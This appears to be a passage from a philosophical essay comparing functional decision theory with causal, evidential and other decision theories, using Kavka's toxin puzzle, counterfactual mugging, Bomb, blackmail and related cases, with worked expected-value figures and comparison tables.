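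Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches and regards this as a major obstacle, but he thinks anyone who believes minds are computations needs such an account anyway. Pragmatic FDT requires the agent to find a match she can check and use, and nobody has proposed one between a brain and the economy. Requiring this is sensible for making decisions, but it replaces the missing fact with a judgement about which matches are useful. Labels cause little trouble for the scanner, since either a green or a red light can stand for "will drink" as long as the light depends on what she would do in the afternoon.

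These objections have less force against the view that intending requires belief. The scanner only reads Fiona's belief, so it doesn't have to run or represent her function. The match has to hold between her afternoon decision and her own thinking a few hours earlier, and under pragmatic FDT, near-copies of an agent are among the easiest matches to establish.

But a similar problem can arise with her own belief. She might expect to drink merely because she has always kept her resolutions. Her belief would then rest on a record, like the engineers' machine, and might not change with what her function returns. In that case, she could collect the million and pour the toxin away, though she would struggle to keep the belief once she noticed that she could do this.

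Ordinary people may also be unable to produce the output that FDT recommends. The proponent of pragmatic FDT suggests that the hitchhiker's best achievable option might be to concentrate on her gratitude until she is genuinely willing to pay. Kavka's agent might similarly make herself willing to drink the toxin. If doing so at midnight would cause her to drink, it would also cause her to receive the million. Carl would then have a reason to do it too, unless the billionaire counted it as a forbidden trick.

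### Whether the offer is a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best on fair problems. They say it would be unfair to scan Carl's brain, discover that he follows CDT, and punish him for it. Kavka's billionaire would pay Carl for intending to drink the toxin, whatever theory Carl follows, but CDT may prevent Carl from forming that intention.

Proponents of functional decision theory answer a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem by saying that agents can choose their actions but not their decision procedure. This answer works equally well if the scanner predicts whether Carl will drink the toxin, since he only has to drink it predictably. It works less well if the billionaire pays for the intention itself.

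Kavka's offer is unfair by the FDT paper's definition because the payment depends on how people reach their decisions as well as on what they do. Someone who decides before midnight to drink the toxin, and drinks it the next day, earns the million. Another person who drinks it gets nothing if she was undecided at midnight and drank on impulse, or if she drank because she had hired a hitman to kill her otherwise, which the agreement rules out. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and then unexpectedly changes her mind keeps the money.

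A better way to repair the definition is to consider only people who decide by deliberating, without forbidden help, and who correctly foresee what they will do. These people intend to drink if and only if they will drink, so the offer is fair and Fiona does best. The alternative is to count forming an intention as behaviour, but then other mental acts, such as following CDT, might count too, and the definition would no longer exclude the cases it was meant to exclude.

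This restriction also removes most of the differences between the toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker. Fiona's $990,000 then supports FDT about as much as her ride out of the desert does. If the puzzle instead keeps the full range of people in Kavka's story, the offer falls outside the class of problems for which Yudkowsky and Soares claim FDT is superior.

### The two puzzles branch by branch

The comparison with counterfactual mugging is clearest when the scanner predicts what Fiona would do after being paid:

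| Branch | Would pay or drink | Would refuse or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging: the coin lands heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| Mugging: the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Toxin: the scanner is right | $990,000 | $0 |
| Toxin: the scanner is wrong | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The mugging figures assume that Omega predicts perfectly. If the scanner is perfect too, the last row disappears, and everyone who drinks ends up $990,000 richer than everyone who would abstain. But the row for tails remains even with a perfect Omega, and someone who pays when Omega asks always ends up $100 poorer than someone who refuses.

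In the terms of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the toxin puzzle with a perfect scanner is therefore all-upside, and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside. The agent in the toxin puzzle doesn't have to ignore what she has seen in order to drink. Timeless decision theory, which lets her update, also recommends drinking, for the same reason that it recommends that the hitchhiker pay the driver.

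Under Gauthier's later rule, an agent compares carrying out an intention with never having formed it. This separates the puzzles in the same way. The agent should drink the toxin but should not pay after tails, which matches the difference many people feel between the two cases.

Gauthier and FDT no longer agree about the toxin if the scanner is right only 99% of the time and the billionaire pays only people who would drink even with an empty account. Always drinking is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000 on average. Drinking only if paid is worth 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900, and never drinking is worth $10,000. Fiona therefore adopts the policy of always drinking. One time in a hundred, the scanner misreads her, and she drinks the toxin even though her account is empty. Under Gauthier's rule, she should pour it away, because drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she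 had never intended to drink. But if she can foresee this at midnight, she can't sincerely form the unconditional intention that the billionaire requires, and she loses an offer worth $980,000. With an empty account, she faces the same choice as someone whom Omega asks for $100 after tails.

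## Other theories that recommend paying or drinking

Gauthier doesn't use FDT's formula but still recommends drinking the toxin. Several other theories recommend drinking, paying Omega, or both. Most of these theories don't require the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. Someone convinced that paying and drinking are right could therefore adopt one of them instead of FDT.

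### Choosing by one's initial beliefs

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham says he thinks it counts against a decision theory if its followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. He describes a theory whose followers don't, but Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) notes that he doesn't explicitly endorse it.

Meacham's agent chooses between comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. She picks the strategy S with the highest cohesive expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible worlds w, of

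- ic(w : S) × u(w)

Here u(w) is the value of world w to her, and ic is her initial credence function, which on one reading gives the probabilities she should have if she had no evidence. Meacham leaves the meaning of the colon open, so ic(w : S) can be either the probability that adopting S would bring about w or the probability of w given that she has adopted S.

With no evidence, Meacham's agent gives heads and tails equal probability, so a strategy that includes paying Omega looks better to her than one that includes refusing. A strategy that includes drinking the toxin looks better to her for the same reason it does to Fiona, the follower of FDT. But she sets aside more evidence than Fiona, who can treat Omega's existence and rules as background. Meacham's agent has to weigh Omega against every other being she might have met, including No-mega, which rewards people for refusing Omega.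 Also, if her initial probabilities obey the standard rules, she is certain of every digit of π from the start. She would then refuse to pay if Omega replaced the coin toss with a digit of π and the digit was even, the equivalent of tails.

Greene objects that Meacham should have changed the time from which the agent judges her plans, instead of changing what she knows. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether Omega's prediction is in her future or her past. If it is in her future, adopting a strategy of paying will cause Omega to predict that she pays, and is worth $4,950 on average. If it is in her past, adopting the strategy can't affect the prediction and costs her $50 on average. On the causal reading of the colon, she pays only if her initial probability that the prediction is in her future is above 0.01. The toxin puzzle has the same threshold if the billionaire pays only people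 who would drink even with an empty account.

These thresholds are low, but Greene points out that a case can fall below them if the prediction is made near the earliest date at which the agent might find herself. A higher price also raises the threshold. If the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000 and starts out thinking the driver's prediction is equally likely to be in her future or her past, she will refuse to pay more than $500,000 to save it. Fiona's decision doesn't depend on the date of the prediction.

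### An evidential theory without updating

Greene's objection doesn't affect the evidential reading, because a strategy can be evidence about a past prediction. This reading gives a version of EDT without updating, in which the agent picks the policy that would be the best news according to the probabilities she held before observing anything.

Learning that she pays on tails would be evidence that Omega predicts payment, and learning that she drinks if paid would be evidence of a favourable scan. She therefore calculates the same figures as Fiona using only ordinary conditional probabilities, and she both pays and drinks.

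The two theories differ when a prediction is correlated with the agent's policy but doesn't depend on her decision function. If the scanner only compares brains with records of earlier volunteers, Fiona pours the toxin away, but the evidential agent drinks it as long as she thinks drinkers are much more likely to get a favourable scan.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis from about 2018, Barnett rejects the evidential approach because it makes the agent abstain for no good reason in the smoking lesion problem, where being the kind of person who smokes is still correlated with having the lesion. But whether she abstains depends on how the lesion works. If it only gives people a craving, people with and without it are equally likely to have the policy "smoke if I crave it". Having that policy is then no evidence of the lesion,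 so she can smoke. She abstains only if the lesion also affects which policy people have.

### Spohn's reflexive models

Spohn wants to show that even CDT recommends drinking the toxin. He thinks other causal decision theorists have gone wrong by using ordinary decision graphs, which show acts and events but not the decisions that cause the acts. A reflexive graph adds a node for each decision, which stands for the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

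In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, the prize is $10,000 and a "cerebroscope" reads the agent's mind. He analyses it as follows:

1. The agent decides before midnight. Arrows run from her decision to the cerebroscope's reading and to her act the next day, so the decision is a common cause of both.
2. To get back to an ordinary graph, Spohn deletes the decision node. The reading and the act are still correlated, so he connects them with an arrow from the act to the reading.
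3. He then applies CDT's usual rule to this smaller graph. Drinking now goes with the reward, which is worth more than a few hours of sickness, so she should drink.

The new arrow points backwards in time, from the act to the reading, but Spohn denies that the act causes the reading. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow", left behind by the common cause he deleted. If it pointed forwards, from the reading to the act, causal decision theorists would remove it before evaluating the act. They remove all arrows into an act because the agent treats the act as hers to choose. They would then lose the information that the act and the reading have a common cause.

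If she instead decides at noon with the glass in front of her, there is no arrow from her decision to the cerebroscope, and Spohn agrees that she should then abstain. So his argument requires the decision she makes before midnight to be her last. He builds this requirement into his notion of being decided, on which someone who thinks she might decide again has not yet decided.

Kavka could accept that definition and reply that this is why she can't decide to drink. She knows that she can reconsider in the afternoon and will then have no reason to drink. Spohn shows that she would gain a great deal by being decided, but not that she is able to be. Fiona doesn't have this problem, because however often she reconsiders, she will conclude that she should drink.

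Spohn also uses reflexive models to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but there the agent may first hear about the boxes when they are in front of her. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

He doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but we can extend his model to it. Arrows run from the agent's decision to Omega's prediction and to her act, and her decision doesn't affect the coin. A reflexive model uses the agent's probabilities when she first decides. If she decided before the toss what she would do on tails, she gave each side a probability of 0.5, and paying has an expected value of $4,950. If she first decides after hearing that the coin landed tails, Omega has already made its prediction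 and she gives heads a probability of zero, so the prize adds nothing to the value of paying and she refuses.

Nesov's agent hears of the game only after losing the toss. To recommend paying, Spohn would have to say that she was committed to it all along, simply by being rational. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's beliefs support the same commitment before and after she hears about the boxes. In the mugging, her beliefs favour paying before the toss and refusing after it. The reflexive model doesn't settle which of these beliefs a rational person's unspoken commitments should follow, and Barnett also finds it unclear how Spohn would answer cases like this.

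### Policy as a physical cause

Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which keeps CDT's causal graphs but has the agent set a node for her policy instead of her act. She chooses the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(POLICY = "do *a* in this problem")). The policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that implements her way of deciding, which is the original source code for a computer program and some collection of neurons for a human. The predictor examines this code or these neurons, or their effects, so ordinary causal arrows run from her policy to the prediction as well as to her act. She doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible, because her code or neurons could have been different.

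Barnett answers three objections to choosing policies:

- **An agent can't choose her policy, because her policy is what does the choosing.** Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each linking a problem to an act. Anyone who is free to choose an act in one problem is thereby choosing between the policies that contain it and those that don't.
- **Asking what a different kind of agent would receive changes the problem.** Barnett replies that the theory still ranks acts in the original problem, and changes only how the agent works out what each is worth.
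- **Policy theories treat precommitment and irrationality implausibly.** Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to someone, with a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. She doesn't remember whether she did. The best plan overall was to preregister and then join, but if the probability that she preregistered is *p*, joining now is worth $100*p* − $50. She should join only if *p* is at least 0.5. Barnett gets this result by letting policies differ only in what she does now, so that her choice of policy has no effect on whether she preregistered. The objection about irrationality uses Parfit's story of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't control him with threats. Barnett replies that what the man does under the drug belongs to the best available plan, and is therefore rational after all.

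In the toxin puzzle, if the intention at midnight is a separate past event, like preregistering in the gym example, an agent who follows Barnett's theory would gain nothing by drinking and would lose comfort worth $10,000. If the same policy produces both the intention and the drinking, she drinks and ends up $990,000 richer. Like FDT, Barnett's theory therefore recommends drinking only if the intention and the drinking are linked, although in Barnett's theory the link is causal.

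Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, "the Curious Benefactor", has a payment of $5 and a prize of $1,000,000. If the agent holds the result of the toss fixed, the theory recommends refusing. If she treats it as unknown, paying has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett chooses the second option and adds a rule that the agent should not update on anything that happened between forming her policy and acting.

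Barnett admits there is no compelling argument for this rule in the mugging, and defends it with Parfit's hitchhiker. But a weaker rule, which sets aside only the observations that the agent's policy could have changed, would also save the hitchhiker. An agent who followed the weaker rule would pay the driver but refuse to pay Omega, as timeless decision theory recommends, so the hitchhiker's case doesn't support paying after tails.

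Under Barnett's rule, the date of the toss also matters. If the coin landed before the agent's policy existed, perhaps before she was born, the rule doesn't require her to ignore the result, so she refuses to pay. Fiona pays regardless of when the toss took place. A digit of π has no date, so it isn't clear how the rule applies to it.

The theories also disagree about copies. Suppose two students build identical agents, who then meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Barnett's agent cooperates if both students copied the algorithm from a whiteboard, because the writing on the whiteboard caused both agents' policies. She doesn't cooperate if the students arrived at the algorithm independently, because her policy then has no effect on the other agent. Fiona cooperates in both cases. This difference doesn't normally affect the two puzzles, because Omega and the scanner both examine the agent herself.

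Barnett compares the theory with three others:

- **Spohn's.** Barnett thinks the two theories are probably equivalent, except perhaps in cases like the mugging, but that policies are easier to interpret than Spohn's decision nodes.
- **Meacham's.** Barnett prefers to start from the agent's current beliefs, because beliefs formed without any evidence are hard to specify and leave out relevant facts.
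- **Graphical UDT.** This version of UDT, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein sketched in 2015, has a formula of the same form as Barnett's. Its policy node stands for the output of an algorithm instead of a physical object, and some of its arrows are logical.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that a purely causal policy theory would fail in a case where a researcher copies an AI's source code and uses the copy to predict whether the AI would give in to blackmail. The AI can then rewrite itself so that it never gives in. They thought a causal theory would give the AI no reason to do this, since the researcher already has the copy. Barnett replies that the original code caused both the copy and the AI's later choice, so the policy node belongs at the original code. A policy of rewriting itself then prevents the blackmail.

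This reply works, but it shows how much the theory's advice depends on where one puts the node. Barnett concedes that the boundary of a policy can look arbitrary. If a smoker's lesion counted as part of her policy, the theory would tell her not to smoke. FDT doesn't need to locate a policy in space and time, but it has to explain what would follow if a function gave a different output. For Omega and the scanner, Barnett's question seems easier to answer.

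### Binding and different desires

Some philosophers accept that followers of CDT do badly in these problems but still think the theory is correct. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis held that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) blame the agent's inability to bind herself. As Greene reports their view, a rational person who can make her present choices control her later ones will avoid these losses, and someone who can't do this loses because she lacks that ability, not because she is irrational.

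Greene rejects both explanations. The driver in the desert cares only about whether the hitchhiker will pay. A follower of CDT who would feel terrible guilt about cheating the driver could rationally pay, and the driver would rescue him. Greene also points out that a follower of CDT with enough charm could persuade the driver to rescue him whatever the driver predicted. The others are left in the desert because of the choice they are going to make, and nobody would conclude that the reason is their lack of charm.

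Greene is right that the predictor responds to choices, but Arntzenius and his colleagues can drop their talk of punishment and keep their main point, that CDT doesn't harm people who can bind themselves. That point doesn't help with either puzzle, because the billionaire's agreement forbids outside incentives and Nesov's agent hears of the game too late to make a binding commitment. Carl, who follows CDT, still refuses to pay and doesn't drink the toxin, and binding only explains why he would have liked more options.

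The guilty passenger example is close to a proposal by Schwarz, who would change the agent's desires and keep CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, a woman who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own does best by staying silent. Someone proud enough would rather suffer than give in to a threat. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

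Pride could solve the toxin puzzle. Suppose that breaking a resolution to drink would feel as bad to Carl as losing $15,000, while the pain from the toxin would feel as bad as losing $10,000. Once he has resolved to drink, CDT recommends drinking. He can foresee this at midnight, so he can intend to drink. Kavka rules this out by making his protagonist someone who readily releases herself from promises she makes to herself. Carl's pride is also less flexible than Fiona's reasoning. If the pain were as bad as losing $20,000, he would abstain and miss the million, whereas Fiona would still drink. If he learnt after midnight that the scanner was worthless, he would drink anyway, while Fiona would pour the toxin away.

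It is harder to find an ordinary desire that would make Carl pay Omega. He has made no resolution to pay, and nobody would suffer if he refused. Caring about the person who would have seen heads wouldn't make him pay either, because he doesn't think that handing over $100 causes Omega to predict anything. He would have to value paying for its own sake. Changed desires can explain why drinking might seem reasonable, but they offer little support for paying.

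### Judging theories by their success

Greene thinks philosophers usually choose a theory of rationality by starting from principles that seem obvious, such as that one should do what is best from now on. He proposes judging theories by how reliably their followers get what they value, given what they believe. On this view, a theory is defective if people with accurate beliefs do worse following it than they would have done following another. Greene also predicts that people will move towards the more successful rules, given enough time and varied enough environments.

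His own theory, inceptive maximization, tells an agent to do what the best plan would have prescribed if she had chosen it at the beginning. The beginning might be the start of her life or, which he thinks is more promising, the start of everything. To show why she shouldn't use just any earlier time, he adds a second predictor to Newcomb's problem. One psychologist gives people $1,000,000 if he predicts that they will turn down $1,000. Before that, another psychologist gave them $1,000,000,000 if she predicted that they would accept it. Both are right 90% of the time. If the agent chooses a plan between the two predictions, the best plan is to turn down the $1,000. Only a plan chosen before both predictions takes account of both, and at that point planning to accept is worth about $900 million, while planning to turn it down is worth about $101 million.

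Greene's agent chooses as if she were at the beginning, when a plan to drink the toxin would cause a favourable scan, so she drinks. Whether she pays Omega is less clear, because moving the decision to an earlier time doesn't settle which later information she may use. Greene lets her use some, for example that a predictor is unreliable. She refuses to pay if she may also use the result of the coin toss, and pays if she must treat it as unknown.

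Whether payers are more successful than refusers again depends on whether the lost branch counts. Greene's standard therefore supports drinking more clearly than it supports paying after a single toss.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested how well FDT agents do in a simulated population. Agents who earned more were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, births and deaths replaced 1% of the population, and 0.1% of the agents changed type at random.

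In his first game, agents met in pairs for a prisoner's dilemma. Each received 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector received 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Topper began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated, and agents who always defected, as followers of CDT would. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 points per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they later took over the population. They had no advantage when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, because they then always defected too. They began to win at around 65%.

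He also had 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half CDT, play the transparent Newcomb problem with prizes of $10,000 and $1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. One-boxing was worth $9,910 on average and two-boxing $1,100, so FDT spread quickly. When he chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. In his third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

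These results show that FDT's advantage doesn't require perfect predictors, but they don't favour FDT over the other theories that recommend the same acts. An agent who always left the $1,000 beside a full box, for whatever reason, would have spread just as fast. Followers of Barnett's theory would probably do well in the prisoner's dilemma too. The agents reproduce by copying, so their policies would have a common physical cause, which would give them a reason to cooperate with each other.

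Topper's method also assumes one side of the dispute about *ex ante* judgement, since it rewards agents by their earnings across all the situations they enter. His games include neither counterfactual mugging nor the toxin puzzle, but the results are easy to predict. If the scanner were accurate, agents who drink the toxin would take over the population. In the mugging, payers would spread if each agent had her own coin, but if a single toss for the whole population landed tails, every payer would end up $100 behind those who refused.

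### The theories compared

The table assumes that Omega and the scanner are accurate because their predictions depend on how the agent decides.

| Theory | Pays Omega after tails? | Drinks the toxin? | Main difference from FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | Yes | Yes | – |
| CDT | No | No | Counts only causal effects, and updates |
| EDT | No | No | Follows correlations, and updates |
| Timeless decision theory | No, by its formula | Yes | Updates on the coin |
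| Gauthier's later rule | No | Yes | Compares keeping a plan with never having made it |
| Meacham, causal reading | If her initial probability of being before the prediction is above 0.01 | On a similar condition | Sets aside all evidence |
| EDT without updating | Yes | Yes | Follows correlations that don't depend on her function |
| Spohn | Only if she was committed before the toss | If she can be fully decided by midnight | Relies on an early decision that she won't reopen |
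| Barnett | If the toss came after her policy existed | Yes | Treats her policy as a physical cause |
| Greene | Depends on whether she may use the result of the toss | Yes | Judges plans from the beginning |
| CDT with binding | Only if she bound herself beforehand, which Nesov rules out | Only with help that the billionaire forbids | Changes her options |
| CDT with different desires | Only if she values paying for its own sake | If her pride outweighs the pain | Changes what she wants |

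## Cases in which the best policy costs the agent heavily

Paying Omega costs $100, and drinking the toxin causes a day of pain. Many people could accept losses of that size to keep a tidy theory. But FDT sets no fixed limit on how much a good policy may harm the person who carries it out, and its critics have constructed cases in which a follower of FDT ruins herself, cuts off her own leg or burns to death.

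### The bomb

The best-known of these cases is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation showed the agent taking Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone's later predictions.

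Carl and Eve, who follow CDT and EDT, compare burning to death with losing $100, and take Right. Fiona sets the node that represents her decision function's output when she sees the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing *D* dollars.

- If she sets it to "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves Left empty, so Fiona loses nothing. One time in a trillion trillion there is a bomb. Her average loss is *D* divided by a trillion trillion.
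- If she sets it to "Right", the predictor almost certainly foresees this too and plants the bomb, and Fiona pays $100.

Left is therefore the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If *D* is $10 million, taking Left costs her less than a trillionth of a cent on average. Left would still be the better policy if the predictor made one mistake in every 200,000 predictions, since the average loss would then be $50.

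This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the story doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, because it was free. A real bomb would then mean that the predictor had made a rare mistake. The prediction would not depend on how Fiona responds to a bomb, so she would take Right. The July 2026 forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by making the boxes transparent and having Omega predict what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. In this version, the Right box contains a glitter bomb, which would take her a few hours to clean up.

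The restated case also omits the simulation. In MacAskill's version, an agent who suspected that she was the simulated one could take Left to save the real agent $100. Like the simulation argument for paying Omega, this reasoning applies only if she cares about the real agent. The commenter who asked what the simulated agent saw also explains that a selfish agent would take Right, because her choice matters to her only if she is real, in which case Left will kill her.

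One commenter also objects that Bomb relies on people's difficulty in reasoning about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although driving a mile is far more dangerous. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left then costs 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs 0.99 × $100 = $99. An agent who sees the fine and takes Left anyway loses $900 more than she had to. This is still strange, but about as strange as paying Omega. Much of Bomb's force comes from the manner of death, but the basic objection still applies with a milder penalty.

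### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill makes that objection with his principle of guaranteed payoffs, under which a person who knows exactly what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because a person who is certain of the outcomes has no need to average over possibilities. One might object that nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever they count as their evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

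Paying Omega after tails and drinking the toxin both violate the principle. After tails, the agent knows that paying will only make her $100 poorer, and by the afternoon she knows that drinking the toxin will only give her a day of pain.

The hitchhiker who pays her driver once they reach the city does the same, and several commenters take this as evidence against the principle. One of them, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the example of an ordinary-looking bet. A good predictor offers an agent 2-to-1 odds on a fair coin. Whoever loses may refuse to pay, but the predictor will pay only if he predicts that the agent would have paid had she lost. With a stake of $100, an agent who pays when she loses gains 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 on average. An agent who follows the principle refuses to pay when she loses, so the predictor, foreseeing this, doesn't pay her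 when she wins.

This is counterfactual mugging with a smaller prize, and here most people would say that she should pay. But unlike Nesov's agent, she agreed to the bet, and people think they should keep agreements. The example shows that the principle of guaranteed payoffs conflicts with common judgements about honouring bets, though a defender could explain these as moral judgements.

Demski, in his comments on the critique, points out that FDT and its rivals disagree about what a decision problem includes. If somebody offered Fiona a choice between a bomb and a $100 charge, with no predictor involved, she would pay the $100. Carl and Eve see Bomb as that same problem, but for Fiona it also includes the much likelier outcomes in which Left is empty. The principle of guaranteed payoffs requires her to ignore those outcomes once she has ruled them out, and FDT denies that she should. The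 principle therefore can't persuade someone who already accepts FDT, though it may persuade people who are undecided, since it is hard to think of a simpler rule for choosing under certainty.

### Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares present a similar case as a success for their theory. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. Because publication would hurt her too, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter.

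Carl and Eve would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and sends them letters. Fiona compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. If she would pay, she always gets a letter and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, she gets a letter only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she would pay. If the chance of this mistake is *e*, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy as long as *e* is below 0.1%.

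In the paper's example, *e* is 0.09% and refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say she should follow the better policy even if it means "low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". They add that she wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because when she imagines being someone who would switch, she imagines getting more letters. (They also say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. At that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.)

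Any letter that reaches a refuser counts towards *e*, whatever the reason. Suppose that some blackmailers send letters without predicting anything, and that one refuser in 500 gets a letter as a result. Refusing then costs $2,000 on average, so Fiona pays. With these stakes, FDT recommends defying only blackmailers who almost never threaten refusers.

Schwarz makes refusing look worse by lowering the blackmailer's price to $1. The victim has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if revealed, and a single payment would keep it secret. The blackmailer predicts her extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and she is certain she will never face a similar situation again. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, under FDT she should refuse whenever the chance that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse is below one in a million. Schwarz thinks this is insane. She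 is already being blackmailed, he argues, so even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

The proponent of pragmatic FDT treats Bomb as a case of extortion too. A criminal considers encrypting a company's data and demanding $100 to restore it. A failed attack leaves him worse off, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. Refusing to pay corresponds to taking Left. This comparison makes FDT's advice easier to understand, because people see why a company might have a policy of never paying ransoms. But real companies expect further attacks, which gives even Carl a reason to refuse. MacAskill and Schwarz exclude future encounters, and without them the company's refusal is as hard to defend as before.

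### Paying for something one already has

In Bomb and the blackmail cases, the unlucky agent gets nothing in return for her loss. Other examples are closer to the toxin puzzle, because the agent receives the benefit before she decides whether to accept the loss.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published on 29 June 2026 by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case in which everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time predicts which people would painfully cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It wakes only those people. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg.

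Suppose that waking is worth *W* to her and that losing the leg would reduce that value by *L*. If she would cut it off, she can expect 0.999 × (*W* − *L*). If she wouldn't, she can expect 0.001 × *W*. Cutting it off is the better policy as long as *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*, so FDT recommends it even if losing the leg takes away almost all the value of waking. The harm in the toxin puzzle can be increased in the same way. With a perfect scanner, Fiona would drink a toxin whose effects were as bad as losing $999,999. Drinking seems reasonable in Kavka's version partly because a day of pain is a small harm compared with the benefit of a million dollars.

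Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT recommends nothing definite, because there is no fact about what a different algorithm would have returned if the agent's own had returned something else. This fits poorly with the complaint that FDT advises an agent to cut off her leg, since a theory that gives no advice can't advise that. The essay allows for this by criticising the advice that FDT *supposedly* gives. A defender who supplied the missing account of algorithms would still have to justify the advice about the leg. Bentham's Bulldog also corrects an earlier belief about FDT's academic support, reporting that Levinstein does not accept the theory after all.

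In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have existed, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her without a child and $200,000 with one, and never existing is worth $0. Let *d* be the probability that she wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having a child. Having a child is then worth $200,000, and not having one is worth (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000. If *d* is 0.9, not having one is worth only $100,000, so FDT recommends having the child. Carl, who has the same father, stays childless and has a much better life.

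FDT's defenders can object that the comparison is unfair. Carl exists because his father followed FDT, but Carl doesn't follow it himself. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as the agent, Fiona would exist and Carl wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares have already set aside a similar game, in which somebody punishes anyone who acts as Fiona would.

This reply addresses the claim that FDT loses to CDT in a fair contest, but not Schwarz's other point. He is willing to judge a theory by the effects of having the dispositions it recommends, as an engineer would when building an agent. The father's choice isn't an effect of his daughter's dispositions, so an engineer who could design only the daughter would make her someone who stays childless. Defences of FDT usually combine two ideas, that an agent should choose as a good designer would want her to and that she should choose the output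 of a function that others share. In Procreation, these ideas recommend different choices. They don't conflict in Counterfactual Mugging or the Toxin Puzzle, because Omega and the scanner both examine the agent herself.

### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their verdicts mainly by saying that followers of FDT do better. As in the transparent-box problem, whether they do depends on which people one compares. Take 10,000 followers of CDT and 10,000 followers of FDT, and let the blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate loose on both groups:

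| | Followers of CDT | Followers of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a letter | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss for each person with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss for the whole group | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

Followers of FDT do better as a group than followers of CDT, but among people holding a letter, followers of CDT are each $999,000 better off. Schwarz therefore says that CDT wins these cases in one obvious sense and FDT wins them in another. FDT has its advantage because its followers face different and better problems. Schwarz thinks it can make sense to count this advantage, but that it doesn't guarantee FDT a win, since somebody might offer followers of FDT only bad options.

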